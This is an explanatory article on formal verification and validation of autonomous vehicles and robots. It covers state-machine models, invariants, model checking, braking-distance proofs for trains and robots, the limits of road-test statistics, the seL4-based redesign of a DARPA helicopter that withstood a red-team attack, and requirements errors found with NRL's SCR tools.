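# Formal verification and validation of autonomous systems, and the problem of getting the first model

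## What do formal verification and validation mean for an autonomous system?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check a design. An engineer describes a system in mathematics and then proves, usually with a computer's help, that the description has some stated property in every case it allows. Validation checks that the description and the property are the ones people want. Engineers used both practices on other systems before applying them to robots. Chip makers such as Intel, IBM and Motorola were already using proof tools to find flaws in their designs when Constance Heitmeyer of the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) surveyed her group's methods in 2007. Engineers now want the same kind of guarantee for drones, ground vehicles and other machines that act without a human at each step.

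### Automated and autonomous

*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) defines an autonomous system as one that uses software to make decisions without the need for human control. The software is often part of a robot. According to *Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2019), an automated system executes a carefully engineered sequence of actions, while an autonomous system governs its own course of action towards a goal. For example, a factory arm that welds the same seam all day is automated, whereas a vehicle that is ordered to clear a site of explosives and works out its own route and steps is autonomous.

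The boundary is unclear in practice. Luckcuck describes several competing scales of autonomy, the first of which was for remotely operated undersea machines, and finds that none has been universally adopted. A human operator also remains in charge of the mission for many of the military vehicles in this literature.

An autonomous system's physical body affects verification as much as its decision-making does. *Obtaining Trust in Autonomous Vehicles* (Heitmeyer and Leonard, 2015), a talk that raises most of the questions discussed here, classes these vehicles as cyber-physical systems, which combine digital computation with physical processes. Earlier formal work concentrated on the embedded software alone. For a vehicle, engineers also have to deal with timing, motion and conditions on the ground or in the air.

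### Building the product right, building the right product

The standard way to distinguish verification from validation is with two questions from the software engineer Barry Boehm, which Luckcuck repeats: "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation. Verification compares a product with its specification, while validation compares it with its intended purpose, which the specification may not state.

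Testing can be used for either verification or validation. *Formal* verification is narrower and means proving, by exhaustive search or deduction, that a model or program has a property. Validation has no equivalent proof because it compares the system with what somebody has in mind.

### A robot with three states

The mathematical description is a formal model, and here it is usually a state machine. Heitmeyer, in *Formal Methods for Specifying, Validating, and Verifying Requirements*, writes it as a triple, Σ = (S, θ, ρ):

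- S is the set of states. A state gives a value to every variable in the model.
- θ is a yes-or-no condition on states that picks out the initial ones.
- ρ is the transition relation, a subset of S × S. It contains the pair (s, s′) if the system may step from s to s′.

A toy robot that collects explosive ordnance can serve as an example. It is a much simpler version of the ground vehicle that Heitmeyer and Leonard modelled, with three states: *Empty* (nothing aboard), *Loaded* (ordnance aboard, out in the field) and *Breach* (ordnance aboard, inside the base). The condition θ is true only of Empty. The robot can pick ordnance up and put it down, so ρ = {(Empty, Loaded), (Loaded, Empty)}.

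A property is a precise statement that the behaviour must satisfy. Here, the property is that the robot is never in Breach. Breach is a member of S, but no pair in ρ ends there, so no sequence of steps from Empty can reach it. The reachable states are Empty and Loaded, and the property holds in both. That makes it an invariant, which Jeffords and Heitmeyer (2001) define in *An Algorithm for Strengthening State Invariants Generated from Requirements Specifications* as a property that holds in every reachable state.

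Suppose a designer adds a "return home" command but forgets to require unloading first. This adds the pair (Loaded, Breach) to the relation ρ, so the property fails. The sequence Empty, Loaded, Breach is a counterexample. Engineers value counterexamples because they show which step is faulty.

The obvious repair is to let the command work only when a load sensor reads zero. Any proof about the repaired model then rests on the assumption that the sensor never reads zero while a shell is still on the deck. An assumption is a statement about the environment or the hardware that the proof relies on but does not establish. If the real sensor sticks at zero, the robot can drive into the base loaded, even though the proof is mathematically correct. Heitmeyer's notation separates assumptions from requirements. The relation NAT contains the constraints that physical laws and the environment impose,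 and the relation REQ contains the behaviour that the system must produce.

For a realistic system, engineers define variables and rules instead of listing every state by hand. They often group states into modes, which are named sets of states in which the system follows the same rules. Heitmeyer's teaching example is the safety injection system of a nuclear plant, which monitors the water pressure in the cooling circuit. The pressure reading can take many values, but the model needs only three modes for it: TooLow, Permitted and High. The system turns safety injection on in TooLow unless an operator has overridden it, and keeps it off in the other two modes.

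### Searching, deducing and running

A model checker starts from the initial states, follows every transition, tests the property in each state it reaches, and stops when it finds no new states. For the correct toy robot, the search covers two states. If the checker finds a violation, it returns the path that led there. In NRL's own toolset, Software Cost Reduction (SCR), engineers write requirements as tables with a formal meaning, and the toolset automatically translates them for a model checker named Spin. The main difficulty is size, because thirty yes-or-no variables already give more than a billion combinations and one real-valued variable gives infinitely many. Engineers therefore shrink the model first. For the control panel of a weapons system, Heitmeyer reports, NRL cut 258 variables to 55 and replaced several real-valued variables with discrete ones. A counterexample from a reduced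 model may be an artefact of the reduction, so Heitmeyer, Kirby and colleagues (1998), in *Using Abstraction and Model Checking to Detect Safety Violations in Requirements Specifications*, replayed theirs on the full specification and found that the defect was real.

A theorem prover uses deduction instead of listing states one by one, so an infinite number of states is not in itself an obstacle. The usual way to prove an invariant P is by induction over steps: P holds in every initial state, and no transition leads from a state where P holds to one where it fails. In symbols, θ(s) ⇒ P(s), and P(s) ∧ ρ(s, s′) ⇒ P(s′). The second condition covers all states where P holds, including those the system can never reach, so a true invariant can fail it. Jeffords and Heitmeyer illustrate a closely related difficulty with a small machine that has states x1, x2 and x3 and two conditions, A and B, both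 true at the start in x1. The machine goes from x1 to x2 when A turns false, returns when A turns true, and goes from either state to x3 when B turns false. B always holds in x1, but this can't be shown by looking at x1 alone, because the machine may have come from x2, where B is equally uncertain. Grouping x1 and x2 makes the proof easy, because the machine starts inside the group with B true and leaves as soon as B fails. Their algorithm finds such groups automatically, and the resulting invariants serve as lemmas for the prover. NRL's interface to the prover PVS handles many properties automatically, but some still require human effort, and it displays the "problem transitions" of the proofs it cannot finish.

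A model-based simulator runs the model so that the user can change an input, or load a stored sequence of changes, and watch how the modelled system responds. The SCR simulator also logs each state change and warns the user when a run violates an assumption or a property. Simulation covers only the runs that somebody tries, so finding no problems in those runs proves nothing about the others. But it lets people who will never read a formal specification object to the behaviour it specifies. For an attack aircraft, Heitmeyer's group built a front end that looks like a cockpit, so a pilot can use familiar controls and displays and spot behaviour that no pilot would want.

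### High assurance and two kinds of trust

High assurance means evidence strong enough to justify confidence in a system whose failure would be serious. Good average performance is not enough, because an assistant could considerably improve a drone crew's average results without anyone being sure what it does in difficult conditions. In *Building high assurance human-centric decision systems*, Heitmeyer, Pickett, Leonard and colleagues (2015) use artificial intelligence to improve the combined system's performance, with a model that predicts human behaviour and an adaptive agent that assists the operator. They use formal modelling and analysis to obtain high assurance that the system behaves as intended.

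Assurance matters to Heitmeyer and Leonard because people were growing wary of the vehicles. Heitmeyer and Leonard (2015), in *Obtaining Trust in Autonomous Systems*, the paper that accompanies the talk, connect the mistrust with the spread of unmanned vehicles to civilian users such as the FBI and with plans to fit them with cameras and with weapons such as tear gas and pepper spray. In the talk, they take over a distinction that they credit to Dan Zwillinger of Raytheon:

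- *System trust* is human confidence that the system behaves as intended.
- *Operational trust* is human confidence that the system helps the person perform the assigned tasks.

A system can deserve system trust but very little operational trust. The sample requirements in the talk include notifying the operator within half a second if two drones are on a collision course, and within one second if a drone has no assigned target. A system could provably meet every such deadline and still overwhelm the operator with notifications.

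According to Heitmeyer and Leonard, formal verification supports system trust by showing that the system satisfies its requirements. Simulating the model supports operational trust, as do designing the interface well and having people judge whether the planned autonomy will help them. Verification and simulation both start from the same formal model.

The match is slightly too simple, because validation has to support system trust as well. By their own definition, system trust is confidence that the system behaves as *intended*, whereas a proof shows that a model satisfies the requirements somebody wrote down. If those requirements miss the intention, verification gives no ground for that confidence, however good the proof. The cockpit simulator therefore helps to justify system trust as well as to win over the pilot.

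### The research priorities of 2015

The methods are decades older than the current interest in autonomy; NRL began work on SCR in the late 1970s. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) put them on the agenda of artificial intelligence research in January 2015. Heitmeyer and Leonard turned to this document at the end of their talk in Florence that May. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted it with suggestions from many colleagues, and it became the basis of an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The letter, which more than 8,000 people have signed, lists formal methods among the fields the research must draw on.

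Russell and colleagues write that the development of autonomous vehicles, trading systems and weapons has "stoked interest in high-assurance systems where strong robustness guarantees can be made". They divide the work into verification, validity, security and control. Control concerns whether people can still correct a system after it has started to operate. Validity is close to what this literature otherwise calls validation, with an emphasis on unwanted behaviour in a system that meets all its formal requirements.

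They also give the general form of what a proof delivers: "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." For the toy robot, φ is that the load sensor reads correctly and ψ is that the robot never enters the base with ordnance aboard. A verified machine can still go wrong if φ is false in the real world, as with the stuck sensor, or if ψ is not what anyone wanted. Their example of a bad ψ, taken from Russell and Norvig's textbook, is a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible. Because it can empty its own container, it satisfies the requirement by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. Russell and colleagues argue that no further proof can rule out such mistakes, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

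φ is the harder part for robots because the designer only partly knows the robot's surroundings, whereas a programmer knows the workings of the machine that ordinary software runs on. One way around this, which the document mentions, is to prove that the system acts correctly given the information it has. For the toy robot, that would mean proving that it never heads home while its sensor reads "loaded". This is easier to prove because it doesn't depend on the sensor being right. It is also a weaker guarantee, since a robot with a faulty sensor could still head home loaded, and the people inside the base might reasonably want that ruled out.

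### Two gaps in the tools

Every tool described so far takes the triple (S, θ, ρ) as input, and somebody has to supply it. In 2015, Heitmeyer and Leonard named getting this initial model as the first of two gaps. They observe that formal models are rare in ordinary software practice, and without one there is nothing to prove or simulate. They propose synthesizing the model from scenarios, which are examples of how the system, its user and its surroundings should interact.

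The other gap is simulating continuous motion in three dimensions. Simulators that run a formal model compute in discrete steps. Many show the result only as text, though a few, including SCR's, allow a flat panel of buttons and dials. In the toy model, the trip home is a single jump from Loaded to Breach, with no road, speed or obstacles. Operators need to see a vehicle drive to decide whether it would be useful, so Heitmeyer and Leonard connected their simulator to a separate one that models the vehicle's movement and physical surroundings.

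## Why can a proof give a stronger guarantee than testing?

Instead of doing the work of writing a formal model, a developer with a working vehicle can drive it and count the failures. This works well for failures that happen often, but fatal crashes are so rare that counting them would take an impractical amount of driving.

### How much failure-free driving is enough?

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long run without failures is unlikely if p is large, so such a run is evidence that p is small. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which the chance of seeing no failures is only 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3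 in 1,000. A rate of 2 in 1,000 would still be quite compatible with that result.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to cars, counting each mile as a trial. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to do this. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, with no deaths. By the 3/n rule, that record only shows that their death rate is below about 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate.

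The figure of 275 million miles is the best case. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would cause about three deaths over that distance, so it would pass the test only one time in twenty. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference with 95% confidence. That would take the same 100 cars about 500 years.

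*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises such billion-mile estimates because they use the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The criticism doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the formula above. It also has limited relevance to the 11 billion, because that much driving would produce about 99 deaths, and Kalra and Paddock consider the approximation acceptable above 30.

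More frequent failures are much easier to study. To show that they match the human rate of reported injuries, the cars would need to drive 3.9 million miles without one, and for reported crashes only 1.6 million. A larger fleet of 5,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in three months, but would still need about ten years to cover 11 billion. The public would be sharing the road with those cars the whole time. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that collecting enough real-world data for a statistical result means putting unverified systems into use for a long time.

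### A test record for last month's software

The 3/n rule assumes n independent trials of one system with one failure rate. A car under development doesn't meet that assumption, because developers change the software whenever a test exposes a fault. Suppose the 100-car fleet gets new software every month. Each version drives about 1.8 million miles, and a month without a death only shows that the death rate is below roughly 160 per 100 million miles. It would be valid to add the months together if no update could have made the car worse, but somebody would have to analyse the software to establish that, because the mileage can't.

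Small changes can have large effects because faults often come from the way components interact. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three components. A planner generates the path. A safety system brakes hard when the car is both too far from the path and too close to an obstacle. A steering controller limits how fast the wheels can turn at low speed, to protect the steering mechanism. Each is simple to build on its own. But when the car has to make a tight turn into traffic with a concrete barrier ahead, it can't steer fast enough to follow the path, so it drifts towards the barrier and the safety system brakes. Slowing down tightens the steering limit, which makes the turn even harder. The car can end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. An analysis traced the fault to an unlucky choice of parameters for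 the planned paths and found no inherent flaw in the software design. Testers would have found the fault only if they happened to try that kind of turn.

The independence of test runs is doubtful even when the software stays the same. A tester learns much less from a thousand trips down one sunny road than from a thousand trips on different roads in different weather. Some systems also learn as they operate, so they change without a new release. Learning or a move to new surroundings can weaken or invalidate earlier verification, as Leahy and colleagues point out, and this applies to proofs as well as tests.

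### Two checks that cover every run

A proof by induction covers every run of the system, not just a sample. An engineer only has to show that the invariant P holds in every initial state and that every transition preserves it. P then holds in the first state of any run, therefore in the second, and so on for as long as the run lasts.

A true invariant can fail the second check because that check also covers states the system never reaches. For example, a well-controlled train never travels at 50 m/s one metre before the end of the track it may use, but the check includes that state. "The train has not passed the end" is true there and becomes false a moment later. The remedy is to find a stronger statement, I, that passes both checks and implies the property.

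For the train, a good choice of I is "the train can still stop in the remaining distance". The fast train one metre from the end violates I, so the proof no longer has to cover that case.

### Visiting every state

A model checker proves the same result without anyone needing to think of I. When its search finds no new states, the set it has collected contains all the initial states, and no transition leads out of it. Membership in the set is therefore an invariant that passes both checks, and it is the strongest possible invariant. If P holds in every state in the set, the proof is complete.

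The difficulty is that the set can be very large, because the states of separate components multiply. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe how this happens in the part of a self-driving car that decides whether to stay in lane or enter an intersection. A naive version is a state machine with fewer than five states. Developers then patch it to handle awkward cases found in testing, and can end up with three interacting machines of more than 20 states each, which gives more than 20³ = 8,000 combinations. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues call such a design almost impossible to analyse or debug, though a computer can search 8,000 states easily. Ten machines with 20 states each would have about 10 trillion combinations, and a checker that handled a million per second would need up to four months to search them. An eleventh machine would raise that to more than six years. This growth is called the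 *state explosion* problem. The number of reachable states is often much smaller than the number of combinations, but developers can't assume this in advance.

With physical motion, the set of possible states becomes infinite. A system that combines discrete decisions with continuous motion is called a *hybrid system*, and specialised model checkers exist for it. *European Train Control System* (Platzer and Quesel, 2009) reports that these tools need concrete numbers for most parameters. A check of a train whose brakes deliver 0.7 m/s² would then not cover a train whose brakes deliver 0.6. Platzer and Quesel instead used a theorem prover called KeYmaera, which can leave speed, braking power and reaction time as symbols and prove a result for all their values.

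### When may a vehicle accelerate?

The European Train Control System is a standard for keeping trains apart. A trackside controller grants each train a stretch of track by radio, and the train must not go past the end of it (except at a limited speed in some cases, which this example leaves out). Platzer and Quesel worked out when a train has to start braking. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) use the same rule for a robot that has to avoid a stationary obstacle.

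Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the current speed, A the maximum acceleration, b the deceleration that the brakes can guarantee, and T the longest time between two decisions by the controller. The vehicle may brake whenever it likes. It may accelerate for one control cycle only if

d ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(A·T²/2 + v·T).

The formula describes the worst case, in which the vehicle accelerates for the whole cycle. The vehicle travels v·T + A·T²/2 and reaches a speed of v + A·T before it can start to brake, and it then needs another (v + A·T)²/(2b) to stop. Adding the two distances and rearranging gives the right-hand side.

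Suppose a vehicle is moving at v = 10 m/s, can accelerate at A = 2 m/s² and brake at b = 5 m/s², and has a control cycle of T = 0.5 s. If it accelerates for one cycle, it travels 5.25 m and reaches 11 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes another 12.1 m, so the vehicle needs 17.35 m in total. If it has only 17 m ahead, it has to brake instead of accelerating.

The proof that this rule is safe uses the invariant d ≥ v²/(2b), which means that the vehicle can still stop in time. For motion in a straight line, the argument is short:

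- At the start the vehicle is standing still, so v²/(2b) is zero and the invariant holds.
- When the vehicle brakes over a distance x, d falls by x and v²/(2b) also falls by x. The invariant still holds.
- When the vehicle accelerates, the rule ensures that there is enough room to stop at the end of the cycle. If the cycle ends early, there is more room than necessary.
- The quantity v²/(2b) is never negative, so d is never negative either. The vehicle never passes the obstacle.

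KeYmaera completed the safety proof for the whole train system, including the messages from the trackside controller, in about four minutes with no human guidance. For robots, Mitsch and colleagues require d to be strictly greater than the right-hand side, because a robot that touches an obstacle has collided with it, whereas a train may stop exactly at the line. The robots also drive in curves, and to keep the arithmetic manageable, the researchers measure distance in a way that can require up to √2 times as much room as the robot needs.

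Platzer and Quesel also proved that the rule is no stricter than necessary. If a train accelerates with less room than the rule requires, it can overrun its limit. The official specification didn't state this condition. The first model they built from it was unsafe, and they found the missing conditions by working out what a proof would need.

The result also addresses much of the difficulty with changing software. The robot model allows any curve that passes the distance check, so the proof covers every planner whose choices pass it. Mitsch and colleagues note that a later improvement, such as a better sensor or a faster algorithm, therefore doesn't necessarily require a new proof. A tester who relied on mileage would have to start counting again after the same improvement.

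### Every disturbance within a bound

Real vehicles never accelerate or brake exactly as commanded, because of wind, friction and imperfect transmission. Platzer and Quesel handle this by assuming that when the controller commands an acceleration a, the actual acceleration lies between a − l and a + u and can vary in any way over time. Their robustness guarantee is that the safety property holds for every disturbance that stays between −l and u at all times, however unlikely that disturbance is. A tester could try thousands of gust patterns, but there are infinitely many, and the proof covers all those within the bounds, including runs of unusually bad gusts.

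Allowing for disturbances requires a larger safety distance. The rule replaces b with b − u and A with A + u, because the worst disturbance weakens braking and strengthens acceleration. If u is 0.5 m/s², the vehicle in the example needs 19.4 m instead of 17.35 m. The other bound, l, doesn't appear in the rule because a disturbance that slows the vehicle helps it stop.

If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², the loss of 2 m/s² is far outside the allowance of 0.5. With b = 3, the rule gives 16.67 + 1.67 × 5.25, or about 25.4 m. A controller that still relies on the theorem for b = 5, with no allowance for disturbances, will accelerate when the obstacle is 17.35 m away. Half a second later the vehicle is travelling at 11 m/s with 12.1 m left, and it needs 20.2 m to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h.

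An engineer could set b to 3 from the start. The proof would then cover the wet road, but on a dry road the vehicle would stop accelerating 8 m earlier than it needs to. Mitsch and colleagues also mention setting b to the braking power the vehicle can achieve on the current terrain. The theorem allows this because it holds for every value of b, but the vehicle then needs a reliable way to find out how slippery the road is.

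### If the assumptions hold

In KeYmaera's logic, a safety theorem has the form φ → [α]ψ, which means that if φ holds at the start, every run of the model α leads only to states where ψ holds. For the robot and its stationary obstacle, φ is mainly that the robot starts from rest, and ψ is that its distance from the obstacle stays above zero. The most important assumptions are in α rather than φ: the brakes deliver at least b, the controller decides at least once every T seconds, and the obstacle stays where it is.

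Changing an assumption usually changes the property being proved. Once obstacles can move, no controller can rule out all collisions, because somebody might drive into the robot while it is parked. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove several versions of safety. The distances below come from applying their formulas to the same example vehicle, with obstacles moving at up to 1 m/s.

| Version of safety | Assumption about obstacles | What the theorem guarantees | Distance needed to accelerate |
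|---|---|---|---|
| Static | They never move | The robot never collides | 17.35 m |
| Passive | They move at no more than 1 m/s | The robot never collides while it is moving | 20.05 m |
| Passive friendly | They also react within 1 s and can brake at 1 m/s² | In addition, the robot stops far enough away for the obstacle to stop too | 21.55 m |

Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021) describe in *Safety in Autonomous Driving* how to apply the same conditional form to single components. A *contract* lists what a component may assume about its environment and what it must do as long as those assumptions hold. They write that verification can guarantee the safety of the whole vehicle only within a specified operating environment, which might exclude snow or unmapped roads.

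A theorem gives no information about cases outside its assumptions. On the wet road, a vehicle with 40 m ahead of it would still have stopped in time, but the proof for b = 5 gives no reason to expect that. Road tests have an advantage here because test cars drive on wet roads whether or not anyone thought to model them. Mitsch and colleagues accept that formal verification cannot show whether a model is realistic, so a proof gives the stronger guarantee only for the situations its model describes correctly.

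A proof can still make testing easier. If the theorem is correct, a collision can happen only when at least one assumption has failed, so the probability of a collision is no greater than the probability that some assumption fails. Engineers can test the assumptions one at a time. For example, they can measure braking on a wet test track thousands of times without waiting for an accident. Kalra and Paddock note that ordinary car components suit controlled testing because they are fairly simple and have well-defined operating conditions.

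This helps less with an assumption such as "the sensors detect every obstacle", which depends on the same variety of roads, weather and people that made the whole car hard to test. Many vehicles use neural networks to interpret sensor data, and Fremont and colleagues consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to verify that such components will ensure safe behaviour in real life.

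## What have proofs achieved on real systems?

A proof about when to brake covers only a small part of a vehicle's software. An aircraft also runs an operating system, radio software, cryptography and camera drivers, and an attacker may need a flaw in only one of them to take control. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) worked on this problem in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The test vehicles included the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that had been flying autonomously for years.

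In 2013, a *red team* of penetration testers hired by DARPA attacked the helicopter. Its designers had planned for safety but not for security, and the team gained enough control that it could have crashed the aircraft or sent it anywhere. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by the researchers behind the programme's verified operating system kernel, describes another attack in February 2017, after a redesign. The helicopter was flying itself near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board who never touched the controls, when rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the central mission computer. They compromised some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft.

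### A kernel with a proof

The redesigned helicopter runs on seL4, a microkernel, which is the minimal core of an operating system. A microkernel manages memory, schedules programs and passes messages between them. Ordinary programs handle everything else.

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code. Its developers proved *functional correctness*, which means that an abstract specification of the kernel predicts everything the C code can do. The proofs about trains and ground robots concern a model of a controller, so a programmer could still make a mistake when turning the model into code. The seL4 proof covers that step. For one family of processors, ARMv7, it extends to the machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler either.

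As with any proof, the model still has to be faithful and the property has to express what people want. Potts, Bourquin and colleagues add in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (2014) that the proof tool has to be sound. They write that the hardware description is the only part of the seL4 model that users still have to take on trust.

The specification is much simpler than the code, so the researchers could prove security properties of the specification and carry the results down to the code. A program on seL4 can use a resource only if it holds a *capability*, which combines a reference to the resource with a set of access rights. An access policy summarises what each component may do to the others. For suitable policies, the researchers proved:

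- *Authority confinement*: no component ever gains more authority than the policy gives it.
- *Integrity*: no component can modify data that the policy doesn't allow it to modify.
- *Confidentiality*: no component can learn about another without permission. This needs a stricter set-up, and it leaves out timing channels, where a program infers a secret from how long something takes.

Suppose the policy lets component A send messages to component B and do nothing else to it. Then A can change at most its own data, B's message buffer and the state of B's thread, whatever code A runs, including code that an attacker wrote. But the theorem doesn't cover what B does after reading the message.

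### Rebuilding the mission computer

The helicopter has two main computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and controls the motors, while the mission computer communicates with the ground station and handles the camera. The redesign focused on the mission computer, whose original software was one large application running on Linux.

Boeing's engineers did most of the work, in stages. They first moved the whole application, with its copy of Linux, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security, but it let them split the application into parts that seL4 keeps separate. One virtual machine handled communication with the ground, another handled navigation by camera, and a third component gave both access to the network. The engineers then rewrote the communication, cryptography and mission-management software as small programs that don't need Linux. They left the camera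 and WiFi software in a Linux virtual machine that they treated as untrusted.

The programme's research quadcopter has the same basic architecture, and the article uses it to explain the security argument. The mission computer must meet four requirements: only authenticated commands from the ground may reach the flight computer, nothing else may send messages to it, the cryptographic keys must not leak, and untrusted software must not influence the flight. Only the cryptography component is connected to the driver for the flight computer's link, so every message to the flight computer must pass through that component. No other component can read its memory, so none can obtain the keys. If the kernel enforces these boundaries, all four requirements depend on one fairly small program.

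The evidence for each part of the system varies a great deal:

| Part | Evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | Proofs from the security properties down to ARMv7 machine code | Timing channels and the behaviour of the hardware |
| Initial set-up of the components | Automatically generated proofs that the configuration matches the architecture, and a proof about the program that installs it | The second proof covers a precise model of that program, not its code |
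| Messages between components | Automatically generated proofs for one kind of connection, the remote procedure call | The other kinds of connection |
| Communication, cryptography and mission management | A programming language, Ivory, that protects against crashes and type errors | Whether the programs do the right thing |
| Network component | Careful programming in ordinary C | Ordinary bugs, though an attacker who used one could only tamper with encrypted packets |
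| Camera and WiFi software | None | Almost everything, since the researchers expect it to have vulnerabilities |

The researchers used informal argument to connect the proofs to the overall security analysis. They did not prove one theorem covering the whole helicopter, though they considered a complete proof feasible.

### What the second attack tested

The red team had all the code and documentation, access to all external communication, and full administrator rights on the virtual machine that ran the camera. This simulated an attacker who had already broken into the weakest part of the system. The team still couldn't get out of that virtual machine.

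From there, an attacker can still send false data to the mission manager. The mission manager checks the data it receives, but it is written in Ivory, which doesn't give high assurance that a program does what it should. An attacker could therefore exploit it with plausible false data, which the kernel proof doesn't rule out. The argument for the quadcopter also assumes strong cryptography and leaves out radio jamming and attempts to flood the radio link with traffic. The analysis didn't cover the flight computer's own software. All four security requirements can still hold if an authorised operator sends the aircraft into a hillside by mistake.

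Two attacks on the same aircraft, before and after the redesign, give a more useful comparison than most formal methods projects do. But Boeing changed both the structure of the software and the kernel underneath it. The same partitions on a good unverified kernel might also have stopped the red team, and the article reports no test of that combination. The 2017 flight is therefore good evidence for the redesign as a whole but weaker evidence for the proof's contribution. The proof is still valuable because it also covers attacks on the kernel that the red team didn't think of.

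### The price per line

Potts and colleagues put the cost of seL4's correctness proof at $362 per line of code and its security proofs at another $78, or roughly $4.4 million in total for about 10,000 lines. They compare this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for software that meets level EAL6 of the Common Criteria, a security certification scheme. EAL6 requires only a semi-formal model of the design, informally linked to the code, so on these figures seL4's proofs provide a stronger guarantee at less than half the cost per line.

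The comparison favors seL4 because the $1,000 covers designing, implementing and certifying a system, while the $440 covers only the proofs. Three of the paper's six authors worked for General Dynamics, which planned to use the kernel in its products, and the other three worked for NICTA, its partner in developing trusted systems. The six also estimate that a similar project could now cost about $200 per line, because the first one included a lot of learning and the development of new techniques.

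Even at $200 per line, verifying a system with a million lines would cost $200 million. Potts and colleagues propose verifying only the kernel and a few trusted components, which might total a few tens of thousands of lines. Verifying 30,000 lines would cost $6 million. The saving depends on whether engineers can design the system so that the important property requires only those lines to be correct. This was possible for "only authenticated commands reach the flight computer", but it would be much harder for "the helicopter never hits anything", which depends on the sensors, the flight software and the motors. The seL4 researchers accept that their method can express only properties that the architecture enforces, and expect diminishing returns when a property depends on many trusted components or very large ones.

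### A valve that could open at the wrong pressure

NRL's work with SCR has instead mostly uncovered errors in requirements before anyone relied on the software. The best-documented case is the Weapons Control Panel, which operators of a US military system use to monitor weapons and prepare them for launch. The panel's software opens and closes valves and doors, and a mistake could release a weapon too early or injure an operator. Program officials expected the software to have about 15,000 lines of code.

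A military contractor had written a draft of the requirements, which included six safety properties in precise prose. Heitmeyer and colleagues translated the draft into SCR tables and the six properties into logic. The first property was that the launcher's vent valve must not open unless the pressure difference between weapon and launcher is within safe limits. Two sensors, called transducers, measure the pressure. If a and b are their readings after a step, the formal version is:

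valve starts to open ⇒ (7.7 < a < 15.3) or (7.7 < b < 15.3).

The translation removed duplicate variables, reducing the total from 258 to 233. A tool then discarded every variable it found could not affect the vent valve, leaving 55. Five of these were still real numbers, so the model had infinitely many states.

The researchers solved this by looking at how the specification uses each number. It compares the second transducer's reading only with 1.8, 9.2, 14.8 and 21.0, and the safety property also compares it with 7.7 and 15.3. These six constants divide the possible readings into seven intervals. Readings of 16 and 18 give the same result in every comparison, so the model checker only has to track which interval the reading is in.

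One variable didn't fit this scheme because it depends on the difference between the two readings, and the intervals don't determine that difference. The researchers let this variable be either true or false in the reduced model, which therefore allows every behavior of the full specification and possibly others. Checking the reduced model can't miss a real violation, though it can produce a false alarm.

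The model checker Spin found a violation in less than 30 seconds. In the version that the researchers replayed on the full specification, the readings of both transducers rise from 12 to 18 pounds per square inch, which is outside the safe range. The sensor on the vent valve also fails and shows the valve as open when it is closed. The specification then allows the system to open the valve, even though both transducers correctly show a dangerous pressure. Safety engineers who knew the panel confirmed that this was a real safety violation.

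Heitmeyer and colleagues don't report whether any of the other five properties hold, only that checking each one would involve between 18 and 56 variables. Their work on the panel refuted one property, so it is not a proof that a weapons system is safe.

The work took slightly more than one person-week. *SCR*, another paper from 1998, by Heitmeyer, Kirby and colleagues, gives a figure of one person-month, which includes building a working prototype of the panel. Both figures are low for such a large specification, but the contractor's draft was unusually easy to formalise. It defined most outputs and internal variables with assignment statements, which the researchers could scan, convert to text and turn into tables with minor editing. They note that most requirements documents for practical systems consist largely of prose. A team that starts from prose would have to do much of the work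 the contractor had already done.

The tools showed that nine inputs were never used and one output was never defined, but the NRL group left these errors uncorrected because it couldn't tell what the contractor had intended.

### Errors that nobody needed a proof to find

Engineers at Rockwell, an avionics company, used the SCR tools on the requirements for a flight guidance system. The project leader called the original specification "our best effort at producing a correct specification manually", but the engineers then found 24 errors in it, many of them serious. They found a third of the errors while constructing the SCR specification, a third by running the consistency checker, and the rest by running the specification in the simulator.

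Reports of this case differ on the number of errors and the kind of system. NRL's two 1998 papers report 24 errors and describe the system as an "example" flight guidance system, and Heitmeyer repeated the figure of 24 in 2007. *Tools for constructing requirements specifications* (Heitmeyer, Archer and colleagues, 2005) reports 28 errors and describes the system as commercial. The difference in the count matters little, but a specification written as an example may have been checked less carefully than one written for a product.

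The engineers found the first third of the errors because writing in a formal notation required them to be precise. The consistency checker found the next third by looking for problems such as two rules that give different answers in the same situation, or situations that no rule covers, which it did without exploring any sequence of states. Model checking and theorem proving found none of the errors in this account, so a team would get these benefits from having a formal model even if it never proved a theorem.

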